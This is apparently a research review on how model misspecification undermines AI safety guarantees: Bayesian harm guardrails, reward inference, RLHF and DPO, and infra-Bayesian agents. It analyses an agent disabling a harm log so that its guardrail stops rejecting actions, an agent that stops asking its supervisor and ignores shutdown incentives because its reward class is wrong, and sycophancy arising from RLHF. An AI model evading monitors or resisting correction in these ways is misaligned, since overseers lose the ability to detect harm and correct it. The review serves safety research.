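Neither bound prevents the guardrail from overestimating harm. The guardrail can block every useful action if even one theory in the top set greatly overestimates harm, and Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories of this kind may fit any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

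### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem with ten actions, or arms. Each arm has ten random yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features count towards the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of these features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings and favours arms with a high expected reward.

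If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The threshold is the average reward that the best arm offers in a typical episode, so the most attractive arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
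|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true theory's probability | Almost no deaths for small C, many at C = 10% |
| Averaging | The posterior-weighted average over all theories | No deaths for small C; for larger C, frequent deaths and usually less reward than cheating |
| Top set | The highest probability in the top set | Depends strongly on α |
| Highest product | The probability from the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | About as cautious as the top set with a small α |

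When α is close to 1, the top set contains little besides the most probable theory, so the guardrail rarely rejects an arm and the agent often dies. Raising α toward 1 also increases the agent's reward up to a point, but at C = 10% the agent starts to die so early that its reward falls. When α is close to 0, the guardrail rejects almost every arm, and both deaths and rewards are low. In between, the top set performs much like averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment does not show that it offers a better trade-off between safety and reward than averaging does.

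The true string has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is smaller than that. Bengio and colleagues also let an agent pick arms at random, with no guardrail, and checked how often the top set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But that result came from the less dangerous arms, and for arms with a 50% probability of harm, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

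The hidden string was always one of the 1,024 the agent considered, so these results provide no evidence about misspecification. Adding a bonus for arms with a certain pair of features would have made all of the agent's theories wrong.

### Why the closest theory is not enough

Bengio and colleagues remark that if the truth is not in the class, their convergence result for independent data still holds for the theories closest to it in KL divergence, as in Berk's result. They do not say the same of the harm bound, and it does not follow from the convergence result. If the closest theory takes the truth's place, the bound guarantees only that the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm will eventually be at least as high as that theory's estimate, which may be badly wrong.

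Suppose the guardrail for a purchasing agent has two theories with equal prior weights. Theory A predicts ordinary orders better than theory B by an average of 0.01 nats per observation. Paying an unknown supplier in advance has a 30% chance of emptying the company's account. B predicts this chance correctly, but A puts it at one in a million. No order so far has involved such a payment.

With α = 0.001, B leaves the top set when its weight falls below 0.1%, which means A is 6.9 nats ahead. This is expected after about 690 observations. Until then, the guardrail estimates the risk of an advance payment at 30% and rejects it. Afterwards, it estimates the risk at one in a million and approves the payment.

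This can happen only because both theories are false. If B were true, A's posterior probability could not keep growing relative to B's. The truth predicts ordinary orders at least as well as A does and advance payments at least as well as B does, but no theory in the class does both.

The other guardrails fail too. With C = 1%, averaging approves the payment after about 340 observations, and the highest-product rule approves it after about 1,260. Lowering α to one in a million keeps B in the top set for only about 1,380 observations. To keep B there for a million observations, α would have to be around 10^−4343, and the top set would then probably include some theory that predicts disaster from every order.

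Observing some advance payments might not help either. Each one favors B over A by about 3.5 nats on average, so B would fit the data better overall only if they made up more than one observation in 350. If the first one empties the account, B gains 12.6 nats at once, but after about 1,950 ordinary observations even that is too little to bring B back into the top set.

If two theories are equally far from the truth, as the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 are in the fair coin example, the guardrail may never settle on a decision. Suppose only one of them predicts a particular danger. With α = 0.001, that theory has about a 43% chance of being outside the top set after 10,000 tosses, and the guardrail will keep switching between rejecting the dangerous action and approving it.

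Bengio has long been concerned about this kind of failure. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he says we cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he hopes that more computing power will make guardrails safer, because their estimates will approach the exact posterior. In the two-theory example, however, the exact posterior leads the guardrail to approve the payment.

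### What could replace a true theory

As with the imitator, the guardrail needs only one safe theory in the top set, and that theory can be false. Here, a theory is safe if it does not underestimate the harm of the proposed action. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes a similar point about a controller whose model predicts a set of possible next states for each action. Even if the real next state is outside this set, the controller stays safe as long as the worst predicted state is at least as dangerous as the real one. Theory B does not underestimate the harm of advance payments, but it predicts ordinary orders slightly worse, so its posterior falls too low for it to stay in the top set.

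A bound can also include a term for the model's error, so it weakens gradually as the error grows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that an agent estimates utility (how good an outcome is) to within ε of the true value for every possible history. If the agent plans perfectly and a bad event lowers the true utility by at least 1, the probability of the event is at most 4ε, or 0.4% for ε = 0.001.

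The harm bound could have a similar term. If some theory in the top set is always within ε of the true probability of harm, the true probability is at most ε above the guardrail's estimate. But ε has to cover the error on the worst action, not the average error. Once A is the only theory left in the top set, ε is about 30 percentage points, however well A predicts everything else.

### Harm and recorded harm

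Even a theory that predicts all the data may be wrong about harm, because the guardrail learns about harm from records. As long as the recording works, a theory of harm and a rival theory of recorded harm fit the data equally well.

If the recording fails, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an order does harm but the log shows nothing because the agent has disabled it. The harm theory gave this empty log a probability of 0.1% and the recorded-harm theory gave it 50%, so the harm theory's relative weight falls by a factor of 500. If the two theories started with equal weights and α is 0.001, a second such failure removes the harm theory from the top set. The guardrail then stops rejecting actions for harm that the log doesn't show.

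Bengio and colleagues reply that preventing the first act of tampering can be enough. The probability that both theories stay in the top set until the recording first fails approaches 1 as α approaches zero. If the harm theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can reject any action likely to be the first tampering, so the recording keeps working and the harm theory keeps its weight.

This argument requires the harm theory to predict which actions would interfere with the records, including indirect ones that nobody has tried. The argument also covers only the agent's actions. If a log breaks by itself, the weights shift just as much, but the guardrail has no action to reject.

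### Partial theories and newer proposals

The guardrail also needs a way to compute its posterior. One of Bengio's co-authors agreed in a forum post that this is the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. A theory that explains all the data would generally be too large to use in the calculation. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before they do something risky. Such bounds might also remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

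In the two-theory example, B's useful claim is that paying unknown suppliers in advance often empties the account. A partial theory that made only this claim would make no predictions about ordinary orders, so A could not overtake it on those orders. But Bayes' rule cannot update the partial theory's weight, because the rule needs the probability that each theory gives to every observation. The paper does not propose another rule. A workable one would also have to limit the influence of alarming claims, since anyone can invent one about an action that nobody has tried.

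Two proposals from 2026 keep complete hypotheses. In one of them, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, the agent has a universal Bayesian prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky. The paper proves that, while optimizing, the agent does not trigger any event with a simple description until a mentor has done so. The prior is similar to the one in Solomonoff induction, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

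The second proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit of which Bengio is co-president. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code. A guardrail withholds any answer that the system predicts would raise the risk of harm too much. The main theorem sets an upper limit on the probability that training produces a *dangerous* predictor, one that would cause too much risk even behind the guardrail. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, at any given level of error, and training can raise this share at most a thousandfold, the limit is one in a million. The paper argues that the initial share and the increase should both be small but acknowledges that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

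Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still require the class to contain a correct model. They justify this by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. The theorem about dangerous predictors does not use this requirement, because it measures danger by the probability of harm under the posterior. But if the posterior has concentrated on theory A, a predictor that matches it perfectly can count as safe while approving payments with a 30% chance of emptying the account.

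The paper acknowledges that misspecification can make the posterior wrong, and it separately assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also notes that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, but recommends the system as a guardrail for the most advanced AI. Approving an advance payment because of theory A would be an honest mistake, and the guardrail would repeat it with every unknown supplier until the losses provided enough evidence against A to erase its lead over the other theories.

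## How wrong can inferred rewards be when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

Nobody keeps a record of everything people want. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or reward inference, is a way to estimate a person's preferences from their choices. It represents the preferences as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step the person might take. It also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that links rewards to choices. Realizability therefore requires both that the true reward function is in the class the learner considers and that the behavioural model is right. The behavioural model is almost always wrong, because no simple rule describes how people choose.

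### Three models of how people choose

Most methods use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows:

- *Optimality*: the person always takes an action with the highest value, including the value of its later consequences.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the action's value if the person acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions.
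- *Causal entropy maximization*: the person maximizes total reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for choosing randomly at each step.

The Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximizing models can disagree about which action is most likely. Suppose a supervisor can buy from one supplier with a single product, which she values at 1, or from another with ten products, which she values at 0.5 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational supervisor goes to the first supplier 62% of the time. With α = 1, an entropy-maximizing supervisor goes to the second 86% of the time, because the model adds a bonus for choosing among ten products.

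With two options, A and B, the Boltzmann model makes the log odds of choosing A equal to β times the reward gap between them. If the supervisor picks supplier A 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of about 1. If the true β is 2, the true gap is about 0.5, but the learner still ranks A above B.

A supervisor's false belief can cause a worse error. Suppose A and B sell the same goods, and the supervisor wants the lower price but wrongly thinks A is cheaper, so buys from A. A learner that knows the real prices, and assumes the supervisor does too, will conclude for any positive value of β that the supervisor prefers to pay more.

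Both explanations predict the 73% perfectly. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans note that machine learning is good at predicting observed variables but less reliable at inferring hidden ones, such as a person's reward. They also point out that misspecification can arise outside the model of biases, for example when the learner has only short-term data about each person. If the supervisor accepts a month of losses to win a long contract, a learner with data from only that month may infer that the supervisor prefers to lose money.

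### Can a learner discover the biases too?

An obvious response is to learn the behavioural model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour cannot settle both, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three explanations fit everything that the supervisor does:

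- The supervisor has no preferences and just follows a fixed rule.
- The supervisor wants to do exactly what the supervisor does, and always takes the most rewarding action.
- The supervisor wants the opposite, and always takes the least rewarding action.

A preference for simple explanations does not help. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain almost nothing else. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is longer. If it is 100 bits longer, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit favours each absurd explanation over it by about 10^30 to one, and no observation of behaviour changes these odds. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account also gives an explanation of similar length in which the person wants the opposite.

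This is a failure of identifiability, like the one with the fraud log. The argument is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the realistic account is the shortest in some contrived languages. They conclude that designers must add assumptions about people that cannot be learned from observation alone, such as that people do not usually pick the worst available action. Any such assumption can be wrong, so the next question is how much error in a behavioural model is tolerable.

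### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate's framework assumes unlimited data. The person's real rule g turns the true reward function into behaviour. The learner assumes a rule f and picks a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under f. The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g if the learned reward function is always equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean either that both functions have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

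| Assumed model | When the learner gets the best policies right | When it gets the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right and the person takes every optimal action some of the time | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Causal entropy maximization | No simple description | If only α is wrong |

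The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates errors about human behaviour better than the other two. Suppose the supervisor chooses the best of three suppliers 60% of the time, the second-best 10% and the worst 30%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality identifies the best supplier correctly but ranks the worst one second. This does no harm while the best supplier is available, but if it closes, the learner will choose the worst supplier over the second-best.

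None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong *transition model*, the description of how actions change the world. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still lead to a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work.

### When tiny errors reverse the reward

The later work found otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance between reward functions. A behavioural model is ε-robust to a different real rule if it meets three conditions:

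1. Every reward function that the learner could infer from the person's behaviour is within ε of the true one.
2. The same holds when the behavioural model is correct.
3. The person never behaves in a way that the model rules out.

The distance between two reward functions depends only on differences that can change how they rank policies. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart.

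By this measure, no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann and entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1 if the observed policy may be even slightly off. Suppose β = 1 and the supervisor prefers A to B by 0.01, and so chooses A 50.25% of the time. If the supervisor preferred B by 0.01 instead, that share would be 49.75%. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, and an even smaller change is enough when the preference is weaker. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding 10 to every reward makes them all large without changing any preference. A designer could avoid the problem if they knew how weak and how strong the supervisor's preferences can be.

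Even a small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose the learner assumes that the supervisor discounts future rewards by 1% a month, when the real rate is 2%. Take any reward function that fits the supervisor's behaviour, add 9,900 for placing an order, and subtract 10,000 when payment falls due a month later. At 1% these changes cancel, so the new function fits equally well and the learner may settle on it. At the real rate, the later loss is worth only 9,800 today, so every order looks 100 better than it should. Larger changes produce a larger error, so the error can be large however close the two rates are. Skalse and Abate prove that the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

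They prove the same for transition models. Suppose someone is walking on ice, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for a step to the right on ice, so we cannot tell from the person's behaviour which one they have. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, the two functions reward opposite directions.

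The discount and transition results matter most when someone uses the learned reward in a new setting. If an agent plans in the original setting with the same wrong discount factor and transition model, the errors cancel. Under the Boltzmann model, for instance, the agent chooses the actions that the person takes most often, which a designer could also achieve by training an imitator.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their distance measure is strict and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees. A small distance limits the regret from preferring any policy to any other, including policies that nobody would use, so two reward functions with the same best policy can still be far apart. The analysis is also worst-case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Restricting the class of reward functions could remove such pairs, but this helps only if the class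 still contains the true reward function.

### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ and measure the squared difference between the inferred and true parameters. Their first result, for continuous actions, is negative. For any data set, a person's behaviour could be extremely close to the assumed model and the inferred reward could still be badly wrong. The proof makes this person behave oddly at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

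Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. In other words, as the parameters move away from the values that fit best, the log-likelihood of the data must fall at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. The average squared error is then at most

(2/c) · (average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions at the true reward).

If the model fits well at the true reward, its best-fitting reward must be close to the true one, because the fit would otherwise worsen too much between the two. In the example with two suppliers, the true gap is 0.5 and β is 2, while the learner assumes β = 1. At the true gap, the learner's model predicts that the supervisor picks A 62% of the time, but the actual rate is 73%, a divergence of 0.026 nats. If all gaps are known to lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.197 and the bound on the squared error is 0.27, close to the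 actual value of 0.25. But if gaps can be as large as 10, c falls to about 0.000045, since a Boltzmann-rational person with such strong preferences almost always picks the option they prefer. The bound is then above 1,100, too large to exclude any gap in that range.

The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues construct a small navigation problem in which going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of values.

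The two papers disagree mostly about how to measure error. If the true gap is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, Hong and colleagues' squared error is 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum. The mistake hardly matters for a single order, but if the gap is per unit and an agent can order a million units, the loss is 10,000. Hong and colleagues accept that some environments amplify small differences between reward functions, so they do not try to bound the loss from acting on the inferred reward.

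Experiments tested the bound with simulated people in three small grid worlds. The goal was worth 3, a closer stopping point was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this randomness, and others discounted the future too heavily. In every case, a small error in the behavioural model led to only a small error in the inferred value of the goal.

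Another experiment used recordings of ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate the players. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy. This is encouraging, but the learner inferred only one number in each experiment, and real preferences have many parts.

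In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan examined a range of biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves. Some biases even made inference easier when the learner knew about them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward without noticing a bigger one further away. A learner that assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

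### Options that the person never considered

A learner that correctly models how a person chooses still draws wrong conclusions if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper and larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

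Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four grid worlds with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one random set of routes, but the robot assumed the person had chosen from another. For each type of error, the researchers tested six pairs of sets in each world. They measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

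| Could the person choose the best route? | Routes the robot assumed were available | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, and others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's, and others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so the error usually made no difference to the robot's route. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In the worst case, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but every other route on the robot's list is better than the one chosen, so the robot infers that the person likes long routes through lava.

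Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options, because this makes the last type less likely. They acknowledge that random sets are not realistic. In a separate test with a more natural bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This omission produced a regret of 0.67.

### Why an agent may stop deferring

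Uncertainty about the reward can give an agent a reason to let people overrule it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in 2016 as the "off-switch game". Suppose an agent thinks an order has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the supervisor and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Placing the order immediately is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 if the supervisor always knows whether the order is good, because the supervisor will then block it if it is bad.

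This incentive can disappear if the true reward function is outside the agent's reward class. Suppose the supervisor objects to a supplier's working conditions, but the agent's reward functions depend only on price and quality. Under these functions, the order is worth either 2 or 4. The agent assumes the supervisor is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and so would block an order worth 2 by mistake 12% of the time. If the order is worth 2, asking first has an expected value of 1.76, so the agent expects to do better without asking.

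Repeated objections don't change this. Each one raises the weight of the value 2 relative to 4, because 2 is closer to the truth, but the agent never considers a negative value. It becomes certain that the order is worth 2 and that the supervisor keeps making mistakes. If the class had included a value of −5 with a weight of one in a million, then after the sixth objection the agent would have expected the order to do harm.

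Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. They found that this advantage can disappear when the robot's model leaves out features that people care about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. In 2018, Ryan Carey constructed scenarios in which an error in the class of reward functions removes the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on a weaker assumption, such as that one small verified module is correct, instead of requiring the agent's whole prior and reward class to be correct.

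### Language models trained on preferences

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. The usual model of the raters' choices is *Bradley–Terry*, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options.

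*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which people can violate the assumed model of human behaviour: their preferences can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and raters can differ. No reward function fits a cycle, and the one that fits best may be misleading. A proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a constructed example of four answers in two groups, with a cycle in the preferences. The raters favour the first group on average (in log odds), but the fitted reward is higher on average for the second.

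*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that when raters differ, the reward model follows the *Borda rule*, even with unlimited comparisons. This rule ranks answers by how often they win, which can conflict with their average value to the raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A by 2, and the other 30% prefer B by 6 because A does them serious harm. B is better by 0.4 on average, yet A wins 62% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. The paper proposes also using how long raters take to decide, which carries information about how strong their preferences are. This requires a new assumption, equivalent to giving all raters the same β.

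A reward model with a very low average error can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose a language model gives one harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000. The reward model correctly assigns a reward of 1 to every other answer, but it assigns 2 to the harmful one, whose true reward is 0. Its average error is 0.0002. Under the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/penalty weight), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The harmful answer's probability rises to 69% if the penalty weight is 0.1, and to just under 1.5% if it is 0.2.

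*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank all answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model currently produces.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, treating the change in an answer's log probability, multiplied by the penalty weight, as the answer's reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that the standard justification assumes the language model can represent every possible set of probabilities. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so DPO usually can't represent the true reward. It then finds the closest reward it can represent, measured by KL divergence, giving more weight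 to pairs that raters compared more often.

Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts with equal probabilities, and its only parameter raises the first answer's probability as it lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability because that answer usually wins, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best one. With a penalty weight of 10, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. If most comparisons were between the first and second answers, DPO would raise the second answer's probability instead.

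Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training answer. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the language model cannot represent. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from many subjects. Its accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing misspecification. The method's proof enlarges the class of rewards until it contains the true reward again, and it still assumes all comparisons come from a single reward function through the Bradley–Terry model.

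## How does infra-Bayesianism work with hypotheses that describe only part of the world?

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets each hypothesis leave part of the world open, whereas AuxDPO adds parameters until the class of rewards contains the true one. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the learner to model. A useful hypothesis would specify the even bits and leave the odd ones unspecified. No single probability distribution can do this, because it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. Even giving each odd bit a 50% chance of being 0 is a claim that may be false.

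The set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0 leaves the odd bits unconstrained. It is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). An agent with this hypothesis can pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the next even bit is 0, because it gains 10 cents under every distribution in the set. It won't pay even 10 cents for the same ticket on an odd bit, because that bit is certain to be 1 under some of the distributions. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* about the odd bits, meaning it assigns them no probabilities.

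A Bayesian learner with a very large class can sometimes find such a pattern too. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the even bits correctly, whatever the odd bits are. But if the even bits are random with a fixed bias, nobody knows whether Solomonoff induction's predictions always approach the right probability.

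### Choosing by the worst case

Under a credal set, an action has a range of expected values. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the action whose lowest expected value is highest. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Peter Walley, in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, interprets the lowest expected value of a bet as the highest price someone should be willing to pay for it.

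Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black, but they value both bets less on the second urn. No single distribution explains this, because the probabilities of red and black sum to 1, so the two bets on the second urn would together be worth $100, the same as on the first. A credal set in which the second urn's probability of red ranges from 30% to 70% explains it, because the rule then values each bet on that urn at $30, compared with $50 on the first.

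Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change any action's worst case, because a mixture of two distributions gives the action an expected value between those the two distributions give it. Randomizing can improve the worst case, though it never helps a Bayesian. Someone who can take either bet on the second urn for free is guaranteed an expected value of only $30 by simply picking one, but tossing a fair coin to decide between red and black raises this to $50, whatever the urn contains.

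The rule also protects an agent against an opponent who picks questions the agent will get wrong. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an opponent has two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of "yes", and chooses which one to ask. The bettor wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who assumes that the opponent's choice is independent of the bettor's answers expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But the opponent knows the right answers and can predict the bettor's. The bettor would get at least one question wrong with probability 3/4, and the opponent then asks that one, so the Bayesian loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent can include every way of choosing the question in its credal set. Its worst-case expected loss from betting is then 47.5 cents, so it declines to bet.

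### Weights between hypotheses, worst cases within them

An agent that assumed the worst about everything would never do anything useful. An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many credal sets as hypotheses and gives each a prior weight. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages over the hypotheses:

value of an action = Σ w(K) · (lowest expected value under any distribution in K).

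Suppose an order earns $100 if the supplier delivers and loses $100 if not. One hypothesis, with weight 0.9, is that the supplier delivers with a probability of at least 80%. The other, with weight 0.1, allows any probability. The worst-case expected results are a gain of $60 and a loss of $100, respectively, so the order is worth 0.9 × $60 − 0.1 × $100 = $44 and the agent places it. If the agent combined both hypotheses, unweighted, into a single credal set, the worst case would be a loss of $100 and it would not place the order.

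A hypothesis affects the agent's choices only if some actions have better worst cases under it than others. If it allows disaster whatever the agent does, it lowers the value of every action by the same amount and so doesn't change which one the agent picks.

### Updating without contradicting earlier plans

A Bayesian who makes the best plan in advance and then applies Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon the plan later, but an agent that conditions each distribution in a credal set separately may have one. Appel and Kosoy show this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted in 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa.

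The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one it is in. In Copy, the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". If the agent cannot randomize, it has four possible plans:

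| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment on this separately. "Heads" now earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If "heads" earned 0.1 instead of 0 in Reverse Heads, the agent would even prefer "heads", with a worst case of 0.1. Before the toss, it would have calculated a worst case of 0.3 for saying "heads" after heads, compared with 0.5 for always saying "tails".

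The agent goes wrong because it forgets what each environment would have paid if the coin had landed tails. Appel and Kosoy's update rule therefore keeps two things for each distribution:

- the probabilities of everything still possible, without rescaling them to sum to 1;
- a constant, equal to the expected reward from the branches that did not happen.

In the example, the probability of heads is 0.5 in both environments. The agent planned to say "tails" after tails, which would have earned 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. That branch had a probability of 0.5, so the constants are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 and 0.5, exactly as in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan. (The full rule then rescales all the values in the same way, which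 does not change their order.)

A Bayesian has only one distribution, so the constant adds the same amount to every option and can be dropped. In a credal set, the constants differ between distributions and can change which distribution is the worst case. Leaving the probabilities unscaled also matters, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1% can change the value of the remaining choices by at most 0.01.

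The constants depend on the agent's rewards and on its plan for the other branch. If the agent had planned to say "heads" after tails, the constants would be 0 and 0.25, and "heads" would be the better answer after heads as well. An infra-Bayesian agent must therefore take its goals into account when it updates its beliefs.

### Robust bandits

The update keeps an agent consistent with its plans, but a guarantee also requires the agent to learn. Kosoy studies learning in a version of the bandit problem in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action. Other names for it are "imprecise" and "robust" bandits. Each round goes as follows:

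1. The agent picks an action.
2. Nature, which may know everything that has happened so far, picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set for that action.
3. The agent observes an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward.

Nature stands for whatever the hypothesis leaves open, such as the moods of customers or the strategy of a competitor. It can change its behaviour from round to round and react to the agent.

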